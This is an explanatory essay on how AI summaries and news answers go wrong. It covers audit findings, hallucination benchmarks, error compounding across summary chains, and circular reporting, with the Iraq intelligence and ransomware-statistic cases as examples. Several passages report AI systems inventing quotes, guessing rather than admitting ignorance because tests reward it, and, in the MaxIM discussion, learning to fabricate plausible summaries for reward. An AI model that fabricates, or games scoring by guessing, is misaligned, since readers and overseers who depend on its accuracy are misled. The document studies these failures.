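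They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. People often quote only this figure, but it counts problems with sourcing and context as well as accuracy, so it is not the share of answers that were false. Significant sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of answers, and included missing citations and citations that did not support the claim. Significant accuracy problems affected 20%, and 14% lacked important context. Gemini raised the total, with significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers. The other three assistants had overall rates of 30% to 37%. On accuracy, all four assistants, including Gemini, were within a few percentage points of one another.

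Of the 1,053 answers that quoted someone directly, 12% had significant problems with the quotes. In its answer about the refuse strike, Perplexity invented two quotes and changed the words of a third, replacing a trade union leader's "savage pay cuts" with "drastic pay reductions", which keeps the sense but isn't what she said.

How often answers had problems depended heavily on the kind of question. Leaving sourcing aside, the journalists found significant problems in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 football World Cup, 47% of answers about the number of deaths in the Myanmar earthquake, and 48% of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" An ongoing cyberattack is probably more like the earthquake than the World Cup, since early reports conflict and the numbers keep changing. The Finnish broadcaster Yle noted that assistants often combined articles from different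 dates into one misleading account.

The broadcasters compete with these assistants for readers, and the broadcasters' own journalists rated the answers, so they may have been strict about what counted as significant. That would affect the 45% figure more than the examples, since whether the pope had died doesn't depend on a rater's judgment.

Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the 45% in July 2026, when the answers behind it were more than a year old. In a separate and more recent test, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, staff at the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Many of the answers were accurate, and none repeated the main falsehoods around sensitive topics such as voter ID. But the chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as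 current, and several gave the rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. Newer models were therefore still making both kinds of error, although the findings don't show whether the errors had become rarer.

### Answering from memory

For models from the autumn of 2026, some of the most detailed figures concern a different ability. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, asks them difficult factual questions and gives them no documents and no search engine. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports a "hallucination rate" for each model, which it defines as:

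wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate thus measures how often a model guesses when it does not know. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59% in November and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol had a rate of 55%, both at their highest effort setting. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon (the latter at medium effort) have the lowest rates, at about 4%.

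Astra's 59% is the share of wrong answers among the questions it did not answer correctly, not among all questions. Claude Fable 5.2, the most accurate model on the test, answers 79% of the questions correctly. Its net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, is 67, so it must get about 12% wrong. That is roughly 57% of the 21% it does not answer correctly, so its guessing rate is close to Astra's even though it gives few wrong answers overall. A model can also have a low guessing rate while answering few questions correctly, provided it usually declines to answer the others. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%.

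The test in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) is designed to measure what a model can recall without any supplied text, so none of these numbers is an error rate for summaries. When a model writes a summary, it is given the facts and has to copy them correctly and keep the ones that matter. A model that guesses freely from memory may still copy "version 4" correctly, and one that hardly ever guesses may still leave out the nine unexplained break-ins.

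The two abilities probably both matter when the source has a gap. If an advisory doesn't mention a patch and the summary's format has a line for "recommended fix", the model can leave the line empty or fill it from memory. A model that tends to guess seems more likely to fill it, but this is an inference that the guessing rates alone cannot confirm.

In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points lower than its predecessor on SWE-Atlas-QnA-AA, a test of answering questions about software code. Artificial Analysis found that the new model was more likely to leave key facts out of its answers, even though it scored two points higher on the company's index of general ability. A team that upgrades its model because of a better overall score could therefore get summaries that omit more.

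### Why models make these errors

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) explains fabrication in two steps. The first concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents. The paper proves that pretraining leads to a model that makes errors even if every document is correct.

Their proof relates writing valid statements to the easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid. To write only valid statements, a model would in effect have to tell them from invalid ones, and where it can't, some of what it writes will be wrong. Telling them apart is hardest for facts that follow no pattern. A model can learn English plurals from thousands of examples and apply the rule to a new word. But no rule yields the date on which a football club last played in Britain, so a model that has not retained the date can only produce a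 plausible one. The proof does allow for a model that makes no errors, such as one that answers "I don't know" to everything.

In the second step, they argue that later training and testing discourage models from admitting ignorance. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A model with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average by guessing and nothing by admitting ignorance, so it should always guess. If a wrong answer loses a point, the same guess earns an average of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 points. A guess with probability *p* of being right then earns an average of *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 points, so guessing helps only if *p* is above one half. Artificial Analysis scores its memory test this way.

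The range from 4% to 59% among leading models fits this argument, since it suggests that guessing depends heavily on what a developer trains for. Knowing the cause may not be enough to prevent guessing, since OpenAI published the research and its own newest model is near the top of that range. The company may have accepted some guessing to get better scores elsewhere, because on any test that doesn't penalize wrong answers, a model that guesses will do better than an equally knowledgeable one that abstains.

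The same argument applies less well to overgeneralisation, because the correct wording is in the source and the model does not have to guess. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that the people who rate answers during training prefer confident, widely applicable ones, and that models therefore learn to drop the qualifications. This is plausible, but their study did not test it. They did find that the odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower at a temperature of zero than at 0.7. Temperature is a setting that controls how much a model varies its wording, and many chat interfaces do not let users change it.

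A summary may omit something the reader needs simply because every summary has to leave things out, and a model that hasn't been told what the reader is about to decide can only go by what usually matters in documents of that type.

### What has improved

Google's models guess much less than they used to. The Decoder reported guessing rates in late 2025 of 88% for Gemini 3 Pro, 81% for GPT-5.1 and 64% for Grok 4. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) credits part of that model's progress to fewer hallucinations. Artificial Analysis changed its questions in October 2026, which makes rates harder to compare over time. But it removed questions that had become too easy, and the guessing rate ignores correct answers, so most of the fall from 88% to 4% is probably real.

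Some newer tests also penalize fabrication in work based on supplied documents. In Harvey LAB-AA v1.1, a set of 120 legal tasks, Artificial Analysis checks each piece of work against the source documents. A single material hallucination sets the task's score to zero, even if the work meets every other requirement. If Kalai and colleagues are right about incentives, more such tests should reduce fabrication in summaries. They would do less to reduce omissions unless the requirements list the facts a summary must include.

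The BBC tested AI assistants' news answers in December 2024 and again as part of the larger 2025 study. Between its two rounds, significant problems of any kind fell from 51% to 37% of answers, and problems with context fell from 22% to 13%. The BBC mostly used paid versions of the assistants in the first round and free ones in the second, so the comparison may understate the progress. Accuracy improved least, with significant problems falling from 31% to 25%, and ChatGPT and Perplexity did not improve on it. The assistants also refused fewer questions, 3% in the first round and 0.5% in the full 2025 study.

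## What happens to errors when summaries are summarised again

At the fictional water utility, the advisory becomes a summary, then part of a digest, then a form, and nobody reopens the original advisory along the way. Errors add up even when each of the three steps is fairly accurate.

### The arithmetic of a chain

Suppose each step spoils a claim with probability *e*. The claim survives one step with probability 1 − *e*, and it survives *n* steps with probability

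(1 − *e*)ⁿ

If the 40 claims in a digest each pass through three steps, with a 2% chance of error at each step, each claim has a 0.98³ = 94.1% chance of arriving intact. On average, about 2.4 of the 40 will be wrong. The chance of avoiding an error at all 120 opportunities (40 claims times three steps) is 0.98¹²⁰, or about 9%, so there is a 91% chance that at least one claim is wrong.

If the manager's decision depends on only three of the 40 claims, there are nine opportunities for an error that could affect it. The chance of at least one such error is 1 − 0.98⁹, or about 17%.

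The 2% is an assumption and may be too low. The older commercial models that Min and colleagues tested averaged 87% for faithfulness in a single step. If each step lost 13% of the remaining faithful sentences, only 66% would still be faithful after three steps. Current models probably do better, but it is unclear by how much.

The formula also assumes that errors are independent and that no later step repairs them. Real errors tend to cluster, either in claims that are hard to summarise or in runs where the software goes badly wrong. The table compares these patterns, assuming in each case that a step spoils 2% of the original claims on average.

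| Where the errors fall | Wrong claims expected after three steps | Chance of at least one | Chance that a decision resting on three random claims rests on a wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| On any claim, independently | 2.4 | 91% | 17% |
| Only on four hard claims, each with a 20% risk per step | 2.0 | 93% | 14% |
| Only in bad runs (one step in ten), which spoil a fifth of the claims | 2.4 | 27% | 14% |

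If errors fall only on hard claims, the 14% is an average over decisions with very different risks. A decision that rests on three easy claims is safe, but if one of the three is hard, the decision has a 49% chance of going wrong. Claims that decide something are often hard because they are new, disputed or full of qualifications, so the true risk is probably above 14%.

Bad runs concentrate errors in some digests. Nearly three quarters of digests contain no wrong claims, and the rest contain about nine each. Finding one error in a digest is therefore a good reason to distrust its other claims.

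A model can correct an error only while the text still contains evidence of it. For example, it may correct a sentence that mentions version 5 when the rest of the text mentions version 4.

### Why later steps cannot restore what is gone

Information theory has a theorem about this, the data-processing inequality. In plain words, no later step can recover what an earlier one dropped without going back to the source. If *X* is the source, *Y* is a summary of it, and *Z* is a summary made only from *Y*, then

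I(*X*; *Z*) ≤ I(*X*; *Y*)

Here I stands for mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another.

Once the utility's first summary omits the nine unexplained break-ins, a better model at the next step won't recover them. It might sensibly add that "the attackers may have had other ways in", but it would have added the same caveat if the investigators had explained all eleven break-ins, so the manager can't learn from it what they found.

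The inequality allows for steps that lose nothing, such as a program copying the text. *ConCise* (2026), a paper on AI systems that search for evidence in several rounds, writes the inequality with a strict "less than" sign, which is slightly too strong because the two sides are equal when the summary keeps everything relevant. The theorem also covers only information that comes through the chain. If the model has retained the advisory from its training, or another document repeats the missing fact, the model in effect has a second route to the source.

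*ConCise* is mainly about whether losses accumulate from round to round. Many systems keep a running summary, rewriting the old one together with the new evidence each time. After ten rounds, the system has written a fact from round one ten times and a fact from round ten once. At an error rate of 2% per rewrite, the older fact has an 82% chance of being intact and the newer one 98%, even if the older one matters more. The paper's alternative is to write each round's conclusion once and never compress it again, but the notes then grow with every round.

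A running summary can also gain false claims. *MaxIM* (2026) considers a model that learns to write summaries that help with a later task. If training rewards only usefulness, the model can succeed by inventing plausible text that happens to go with the right answers. The paper proposes rewarding the model for tying each new summary closely to its input. That should discourage new fabrications, but the input includes the previous summary, so an old fabrication could count as evidence.

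### Experiments with long chains

In 1932, the psychologist Frederic Bartlett introduced a method for studying chains of retelling, called serial reproduction. One person reads a text and reproduces it, the next person works from that version, and so on, as in the children's game of telephone. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) trace their experiment in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* back to Bartlett. People in such chains typically retell from memory, whereas a model has the whole previous text in front of it, so its losses come from rewriting rather than forgetting.

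Perez and colleagues ran chains of 50 steps with six models and 20 starting texts. In each chain, the models had to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it. The researchers tracked toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length, so their results concern style and tone, not facts. For each property they fitted a straight line:

value at the end = *I* + *s* × value at the start

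If *s* is 0, every text ends at the same value, wherever it started. If *s* is 0.2, two texts that start ten points apart end two points apart. For any *s* between 0 and 1, repeating the process pulls texts towards the value *I* / (1 − *s*), which the researchers call an attractor.

The pull was weakest when models rephrased text and strongest when they continued it, so looser instructions led to more drift. Summarising is presumably looser than rephrasing, because the model also chooses what to keep. On the "take inspiration" task, Mistral 7B's output seemed less toxic than Llama 3 8B's after one step, but Llama's was much less toxic after nine steps. A team that compares models on single summaries could similarly choose the one that does worse in a chain.

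Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, measured facts. They had small models translate short English texts into another language and back, up to 100 times. Another model then judged how many of the claims in each version the original supported. One news item was about a lorry driver, and Llama 3.1 8B translated it through Thai:

| Round | What happened | What the 50,000 refers to |
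|---|---|---|
| Original | A lorry driver got a fine after slabs fell off his lorry and wrecked a car | The value of the car, in pounds |
| 2 | A lorry driver got a fine after a slab fell off his vehicle and damaged a car | The most the car could be worth, in pounds |
| 10 | A bus got a fine after a large rock fell off it | The fine, in dollars |
| 50 | A bus got compensation after a rock hit it and caused an explosion | The compensation, in dollars |
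| 100 | A small car got compensation after a rock hit it and caused an explosion | The compensation, in dollars |

The number is still present after all 100 rounds, but by round 10 it no longer refers to the car's value, so a keyword search would miss the change.

How fast the facts disappeared depended on the route. On news articles, Llama lost them about four times as fast through Thai as through French, though the averages are imprecise. In chains that mixed several languages and models, the original supported only 5% to 8% of the claims after ten rounds and 4% after 100. If the early rate of loss had continued, well under 1% would have been left by round 20, so the survival formula overstates the loss in later rounds. By then, the surviving claims may be too vague to get wrong, such as that something happened on a road.

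Distortion can also level off while most of the text is still right. When the researchers set the temperature close to zero, so that the wording hardly varied, factuality in the French chain dropped slightly for two rounds and then held steady. The model had presumably reached wording that came back unchanged from each round of translation. At a temperature of 1, factuality kept falling. In a separate test, models rephrased English texts 100 times without translating them, and factuality was still falling at the end.

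More restrictive prompts also preserved more facts. Translating a text under tight instructions leaves less to the model's judgment than summarising it does, so this result need not conflict with Peters and Chin-Yee's finding that telling models to avoid inaccuracies often made their summaries broader.

Few real chains are likely to stabilise as the French one did, because the task changes at each step, from summarising to merging to filling in a form. But few real chains have 100 steps, and the lorry story was still mostly right after two. The models tested had only seven to nine billion parameters and were far weaker than those of late 2026. The experiments are therefore better evidence of what speeds up distortion than of how much distortion a current system would produce.

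### Transcription, translation and summary

In *SAUCE*, Sung, Kandula and colleagues (2026) tested a shorter chain with obvious uses for police and intelligence agencies. One program transcribed foreign-language telephone conversations, another translated them into English, and GPT-4o wrote a 200-word summary. For comparison, GPT-4o also summarised human translations of human transcripts. They scored both kinds of summary against the human version for faithfulness and completeness.

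| Language | Faithfulness, human text | Faithfulness, machine text | Completeness, human text | Completeness, machine text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 98% | 95% | 28% | 17% |
| Mandarin | 97% | 93% | 40% | 35% |
| Russian | 94% | 92% | 50% | 37% |
| Spanish | 94% | 92% | 40% | 28% |

The Arabic transcripts had about one error for every two words, yet the summaries still scored 95% for faithfulness. Sung and colleagues found that GPT-4o wrote more generic summaries when the text was garbled, so it made fewer specific claims that could be wrong. They write that the machine steps nearly halved completeness, but this overstates their own figures, which show losses ranging from 13% for Mandarin to 40% for Arabic.

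The faithfulness scores are probably also too high. In a trial on other conversations at the same setting, the support checker wrongly accepted about 60% of unsupported statements when it could search the whole conversation. Under a different scorer, which uses an AI model as the judge, faithfulness fell by 12 to 22 percentage points. Sung and colleagues consider that scorer unreliable, so the real size of the drop is uncertain.

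In one Spanish conversation, a man called Carlos drove the speaker to visit someone, and Carlos "was not given anything" there. The summary of the human translation says that he received no assistance. The summary of the machine translation says that he was "not receiving much attention". When the transcription was also done by machine, the summary mentions a "lack of interest shown by Carlos", which wrongly attributes the indifference to him. Between the last two versions, completeness fell from 44% to 20%, while faithfulness rose from 82% to 84%.

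### Agents that summarise their own progress

An AI agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps, often can't keep everything it has read in view, so it writes notes and works from those. In *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026) tested what happens to such notes over 50 to 200 sessions, using six models and ten ways of storing memory. They planted facts in the sessions, changed some later, and asked about them at intervals. Accuracy generally fell over time, faster with some memory systems than others.

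An agent has to decide what to keep before it knows what anyone will ask. For example, an agent that collects research papers for a safety team may drop a study's sample size from its notes in March and need it in June. Its answer in June can still be fluent and give no sign that the number is missing from its notes.

An agent can give a wrong answer even when its notes still contain the fact it needs. To find the cause of a wrong answer, Zhu and colleagues first gave the agent the right entries from its own notes. If this corrected the answer, the agent had failed to find those entries itself. If it didn't, they gave the agent the relevant parts of the original sessions. An answer that improved only at this stage pointed to a loss in the notes, and one that stayed wrong meant that the agent couldn't use the facts even when it had the originals. When the notes have lost a fact, no further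 processing of them can recover it (the data-processing inequality), so someone has to reopen the source.

Changing the model that maintained the notes also made some agents lose facts they had previously kept. Memory systems that search stored records were almost unaffected. A team that upgrades its model may therefore want to check old running summaries as well as new ones.

There is also evidence in favour of running summaries. *IterSynth* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a search agent in which one role plans the next search and another rewrites a summary of the findings. The planner sees only the question and the current summary. With existing commercial and open models, this method beat ReAct, a common approach that keeps the whole search history in view, by up to ten percentage points on a test of difficult web searches in Chinese. The full history still contains at least as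 much information as the summary, as the data-processing inequality requires, but a model may handle it badly. In another test, over 59% of ReAct runs ran out of space before they finished.

Wu and colleagues' agent can also search again if its summary lacks something, but the manager's form at the water utility can't. Wu and colleagues scored only the final answers, so they didn't measure how many false claims accumulated in the summaries.

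### How "possibly" disappears

None of these experiments counted words of uncertainty, but an invented example shows how a chain can lose them. Suppose the security company's investigators also interviewed an engineer at one of the utilities:

1. **Advisory:** One engineer thinks that the attackers possibly had help from an insider.
2. **Summary:** An engineer said that the attackers may have had inside help.
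3. **Digest:** The attackers may have had inside help.
4. **Form:** Insider involvement: yes.

The summary paraphrases the claim fairly. The digest then leaves out who made the claim, which saves space and seems harmless if the reader assumes that the investigators made it. The form has no field for uncertainty, so the word "may" is lost. One person's guess is now recorded as a finding, and the manager might start investigating her own staff because of it.

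Words like "possibly" are easy to lose because the sentence still works without them and covers the same topic. Little in the remaining text would prompt a later step to restore them. If each step had a 20% chance of dropping such a word, almost half of these words would be gone after three steps. Even a standard probability word such as "likely" helps only if the next step copies it. A model that adds its own "may" can make the text sound more careful, but it cannot recover the fact that the doubt came from a single engineer.

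Retellings of the Chinese ship story lost qualifications in a similar way. The headline of Lillis and Cohen's CNN article ends with "sources say". The Straits Times headline ends with "Report", which shows that the story comes from elsewhere but not that it rests on unnamed sources. The search-engine description of Barrientos's *One AI Claim About a Chinese Ship Nearly Triggered a US Military Response* drops the attribution. It states as fact that aircraft were in the air, though only two of CNN's four sources mentioned them.

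The description also says that the chatbot "fabricated" the report about nuclear cargo. *The Pentagon, China, AI and PHANTOM-B* (Shostack, 2026) quotes CNN as saying that the chatbot "inaccurately identified" the material. CNN's wording leaves open what kind of error it was, but a reader of the description would think the chatbot had made the report up.

### The analyst who changed roles

In the CNN passage that Shostack quotes, officials "dug deeper" into a report by a special operations command analyst and found that AI had helped to generate it. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* retells this but credits the discovery to the analyst who wrote the false report, saying that the analyst "found" that it came from AI.

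The mistake is easy to make because CNN's sentence has the officials first, then the report, then the analyst, and then the word "found". Shortening the sentence by cutting its beginning makes the analyst the one who found something. The shortened version still includes the analyst, the report and the AI, and gets only the relation between them wrong. The article carries a reporter's name, and there is no sign that AI wrote it.

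The Jerusalem Post also made it seem that all four sources had confirmed part of the preparations, when only three had. In CNN's account, two sources described the boarding party and two mentioned planes, but one source did both. The Jerusalem Post attributed the planes to "the two other sources".

The description on The Straits Times' page changes the analyst's role in yet another way. According to the article, a chatbot misidentified the cargo, but the description says the analyst did. This is partly defensible, since the analyst passed the claim on, but someone who reads only the description wouldn't learn that AI was involved.

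A careful reader of The Jerusalem Post might notice a problem with its statement that an analyst discovered the error, because the next sentence mentions a chatbot "used by the analyst". An AI summary could easily leave out that next sentence and faithfully repeat the statement. A support checker that compared the summary with the article would then find nothing wrong. Someone deciding whether to give more analysts chatbots could then take the case as evidence that analysts catch the chatbots' mistakes.

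## When one source is counted as many

The Jerusalem Post was one of many outlets that retold CNN's story about the Chinese ship. Ground News, a website that groups articles about the same event, listed 298 outlets for it. Shostack, writing three days after CNN, had seen no other article that added new facts, though a reader could take the number to mean that 298 newsrooms had confirmed the story. Together, the 298 outlets are only slightly better evidence than CNN's article alone that US forces nearly boarded the ship. They add a little because the Pentagon had further chances to deny the story and did not.

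This is circular reporting, in which several reports seem to confirm one another but all go back to one source. Sometimes the reports form a loop, and a source cites a copy of itself. More often they fan out from a single origin, as they did from CNN. Either way, someone who counts the reports overestimates how much evidence there is.

### What five reports are worth

Bayes' rule, the standard way to work out how far a piece of evidence should change a belief, gives the size of that mistake. It combines the prior, which is the probability of the claim before the evidence came in, with the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

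Suppose the water utility's manager reads that attackers have stolen her engineers' passwords. In her experience, 1% of such claims are true. A typical source reports such a claim 50% of the time when it is true and 5% of the time when it is false, so the likelihood ratio is 50 ÷ 5 = 10.

Out of 10,000 such claims, 100 are true and 9,900 are false. The source reports 50 of the true ones and 495 of the false ones, so about 9% of the 545 claims it reports are true. One report makes a claim about nine times as likely to be true, but the claim is still probably false because there were so many false claims to begin with.

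The rule is easier to repeat with odds than with probabilities:

odds after the report = odds before × likelihood ratio

The manager starts with odds of 1 to 99. Each independent report multiplies the odds by ten, so the first raises them to 10 to 99. Her belief should be 50% after two reports, 91% after three, 99% after four and 99.9% after five.

If the other four reports are copies of the first, her belief should stay at 9%. The copies would exist whether or not anyone had stolen the passwords, so their likelihood ratio is 1 and they don't change the odds.

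Two reports are independent if, once you know whether the claim is true, learning that one source reported it doesn't make it more likely that the other did. Having different authors doesn't guarantee this. Independent sources often agree because they are looking at the same facts, but they rarely agree on a false claim. In this example, five independent sources would all report about one in three million false claims.

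### Partly copied, or perhaps copied

Many real sources are only partly independent. Two security companies may investigate different break-ins but read each other's blogs. Suppose each later report has some chance of being a copy of the first and is otherwise based on an independent investigation of the claim.

| Chance that a later report is a copy | Likelihood ratio of each later report | Belief after five reports |
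|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 99.9% |
| 10% | 3.8 | 95% |
| 20% | 2.5 | 80% |
| 50% | 1.4 | 30% |
| 100% | 1 | 9% |

Even a little copying makes agreement between reports much weaker evidence, because a copy always repeats the original claim, while an independent check supports a true claim 50% of the time and a false one only 5% of the time. If a later report has a 20% chance of being a copy, it supports a true claim 60% of the time and a false one 24% of the time, so the ratio between the two falls from 10 to 2.5.

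The manager can't tell which row she is in from a digest that reads "five sources report." Suppose she thought beforehand that there was a 90% chance that the digest's sources would be independent and a 10% chance that they would all be copies of one. Her belief in the claim should then be 14%, not the 91% she would get by taking a weighted average of the two rows' answers, 99.9% and 9%. Five independent sources almost never report the same false claim, so if the claim is false, the five reports are almost certainly copies. Even if she had thought there was only a 1% chance that they would all be copies, her belief should be just 42%.

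These figures depend on the low prior and on her seeing only the number of reports. If she had the original articles, she could also look for identical phrases, which suggest copying, and for details that appear in only one article, which suggest separate work. An AI summary that rewrites all five in the same style removes those clues along with the provenance.

### Iraq's weapons

Intelligence agencies ran into this problem long before AI summaries existed. In October 2002, the American agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative joint assessment, which stated with high confidence that Iraq had biological weapons. Investigators who searched Iraq after the March 2003 invasion concluded that it had probably destroyed them in 1991 and 1992.

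The WMD Commission's *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) warns that intelligence services which share reports without saying where they came from may produce circular reporting and "false corroboration". The commission, led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, considered such sharing one reason why Western services had seemed to agree about Iraq.

#### A hundred reports from one man

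The claim about biological weapons depended mostly on an Iraqi chemical engineer with the code name Curveball. The National Security Archive (2007), which publishes declassified documents, gives his name as Rafid Ahmed Alwan. He told a foreign intelligence service that Iraq was making biological agents in mobile facilities. That service passed his claims to the Americans but would not let them meet him. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the Pentagon's human-intelligence service, Defense HUMINT, circulated almost 100 reports from him.

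Three other people each supplied one report about mobile facilities, and the Estimate attributed its conclusion to multiple sources. One of the three recanted in October 2003. The CIA and a foreign service had judged another to be a fabricator months before the Estimate. The Americans never learned who had supplied the information behind the third man's report, so they could not rule out that it came from someone they had already counted.

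A CIA manager argued in December 2002 that some of the evidence that seemed to support Curveball showed only that he had been to a place he described, not that he knew of any weapons work there. Satellite images showed a wall across the path he said the trailers used, but analysts suggested it might be a temporary structure put up to deceive them.

Believing there were other sources also made people less worried about Curveball. A CIA division chief told the commission that in the autumn of 2002 a representative of the foreign service had warned him that Curveball might be a fabricator. He passed the warning on but thought it was "no big deal", because he assumed that other reporting supported the claim. He said he could not imagine that Curveball was "it". When the CIA finally questioned Curveball in March 2004, Curveball could not explain the wall. Travel records had already shown that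 he was abroad during a fatal accident he claimed to have witnessed.

According to the commission, most CIA reports did not show whether a series came from one source repeating himself or from several people, so readers could not tell. The manager has the same difficulty with her digest.

#### The uranium contract

In late 2001 and early 2002, a foreign intelligence service sent the CIA three reports about an agreement by Niger to sell uranium to Iraq. The second report claimed to give the contract's "verbatim text", and its detail impressed analysts, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004). It also matched earlier information that an Iraqi ambassador had planned to visit Niger in 1999. But the planned visit didn't show that Niger had agreed to sell uranium, and a forger who knew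 about the visit could have built a story around it.

When Vice President Dick Cheney asked about the deal in February 2002, the CIA answered that the information came "exclusively" from a foreign service's report that lacked crucial details. A British government paper then mentioned uranium from Africa in September, the Estimate included the claim in October, and President George W. Bush repeated it in January 2003, crediting the British. The Butler review, a British inquiry, found in 2004 that London had relied on other intelligence, so these were not all copies of one report. But anyone who heard only the public statements could not tell how many separate sources there were.

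In October 2002, an Italian journalist gave the US embassy in Rome what looked like the contract itself. State Department analysts soon doubted the papers were genuine, but the CIA's weapons analysts did not obtain copies until January. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, received them in February and quickly recognised them as forgeries. One mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. According to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*, the agency's head told the UN Security Council on 7 March, less than two weeks before the invasion, that the papers were forged. The CIA agreed, and also concluded that the foreign service's original reports had come from the same forged papers that had seemed to prove them.

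The CIA tried to check whether its sources were independent. In February 2003, it asked another foreign service that also had information about a uranium deal to confirm that the information had not come from a third country. The service replied that it was of "national origin". A month later, the Americans learned that France had based its first assessment on the same forged papers. The Senate report blacks out the name of the service that gave the assurance, so outsiders cannot tell whether it was French. Asking was sensible, but a service can honestly give that answer without knowing where its informant got the information.

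#### A warning that did not reach the report

One of the three sources who supposedly supported Curveball had come to the Americans through the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group that opposed Saddam Hussein. His single report said that Iraq had decided in 1996 to build mobile laboratories. In May 2002, Defense HUMINT issued a notice that he was a fabricator, but it did not recall his report, and nobody attached the notice to the report electronically.

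Analysts therefore had to remember the notice and recognise which reports came from the same man, which the reports did not always make obvious. In July 2002, they began using his claim again. It went into the Estimate that October and into Secretary of State Colin Powell's speech to the United Nations in February 2003. A Defense HUMINT official who knew about the notice attended two meetings to check the speech, but he told the commission he had not realised that the information under discussion came from this source.

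In the earlier example, removing a fabricator takes away one factor of ten, but only if someone can still tell which factor came from him. Once an assessment said "multiple sources", a reader who knew about the fabricator had no way to remove his contribution. The commission found that the agencies still had no system for tracing which assessments and briefings had used which source, so recalling a bad report could not undo all its effects.

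#### How much of the failure was circular?

Circular reporting contributed to the error about Iraq's biological weapons, but the commission mainly blamed the agencies' strong assumption that Iraq had such weapons, which made Curveball's story seem sufficient. In Bayesian terms, the analysts began with a high prior. At a prior of 50%, a single report with a likelihood ratio of ten raises belief to 91%, so counting it several times makes less difference than it would at a lower prior.

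The exile group's influence is also disputed. *Misinformed* (Ferguson, 2023) argues that Iraqi exiles created a false consensus by giving similar claims to journalists and intelligence agencies. The CIA's postwar investigations found that the group's sources had a "negligible" effect on the overall assessments, and they found no evidence that the group had directed Curveball. Both could be right, because Ferguson mainly describes the public case for war, and politicians read newspapers as well as intelligence reports.

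The commission also found that repetition in the president's daily intelligence briefing could make the intelligence seem more certain than it was. When one official asked follow-up questions, the answers went out in the same format as new intelligence, so other officials saw a growing number of items on the subject. A chatbot that answers every question about an advisory with another page of text could give a manager the same impression.

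### A nickname and a percentage

In 2008, an American student invented the name "Brazilian aardvark" for the coati, a relative of the raccoon, and added it to the animal's Wikipedia article as a joke. Newspapers began using the name, and the Wikipedia article later cited one of them as evidence for it. By 2014, when Eric Randall told the story in *How a Raccoon Became an Aardvark* in The New Yorker, the name had also appeared in books from university presses. Anyone who checked Wikipedia against the newspapers would have found that they agreed. Citations between scientific papers can form similar loops.

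A more recent example concerns ransomware, software that criminals use to lock a victim's files until the victim pays. In *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, a working paper dated April 2025, Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues claimed that about 80% of ransomware attacks involved AI. Two of the four authors worked with a cybersecurity programme at MIT's business school, and the other two worked for Safe Security, which sells security products. There is no sign that AI produced the figure.

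The claim spread to at least five other places. Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan's *Newsletter #59* (2025) reported that AI now "powered" 80% of ransomware attacks, and the business school published a blog post about the paper. In September, Sivesind (2025), in *When Ransomware Meets AI*, put the figure at 80.83% of 2,800 incidents and said it was "based on comprehensive, real-world data". Rosenquist (2025) repeated the claim on his own blog in *Artificial Intelligence Used in 80% of Ransomware Attacks*, and a network of security blogs republished his post. A search that month could have turned up MIT twice, a trade publication and two blogs, but all relied on the same paper.

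The wording also became stronger in the retellings. In the passage quoted by TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*, the paper attributes 80.83% of recorded attacks to criminals who use AI. "Powered by AI" is a stronger claim, because a gang that uses AI to polish its e-mails might still carry out an attack that doesn't involve AI. The stronger claim was already in the paper's own subtitle, which called the attacks "AI-Driven".

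At the end of October, the security researcher Kevin Beaumont publicly attacked the paper. Gooding (2025), in *Security Community Slams MIT-linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware*, pointed out that the paper cited US government advisories as evidence, although none of them mentioned AI. MIT had taken the paper offline by 31 October, but this did not correct the retellings on other sites, much as the fabricator notice had not removed the fabricator's report from circulation.

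Readers could have traced the sources in this case. Rosenquist's post linked to the paper, and from there they could have opened the advisories.

Much of the criticism also goes back to a few people. Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* quotes The Register, which credits Beaumont, and then quotes Beaumont directly. Counting articles that criticize the figure is therefore as unreliable as counting articles that repeat it. Gooding's point about the advisories carries more weight because any reader can check it. Beaumont's evidence that attackers mostly get in with stolen passwords or through unpatched devices doesn't show whether they use AI for other tasks, such as writing ransom notes. The withdrawal removed the support for the 80% figure but did not establish the true share, which may well have risen since.

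### When models agree

A team that has no second source may ask a second model instead. If both models summarise the same advisory, their agreement cannot show that the advisory is true, because both took their claims from it. The agreement can give some evidence that the summaries are faithful, but only to the extent that the models make different mistakes.

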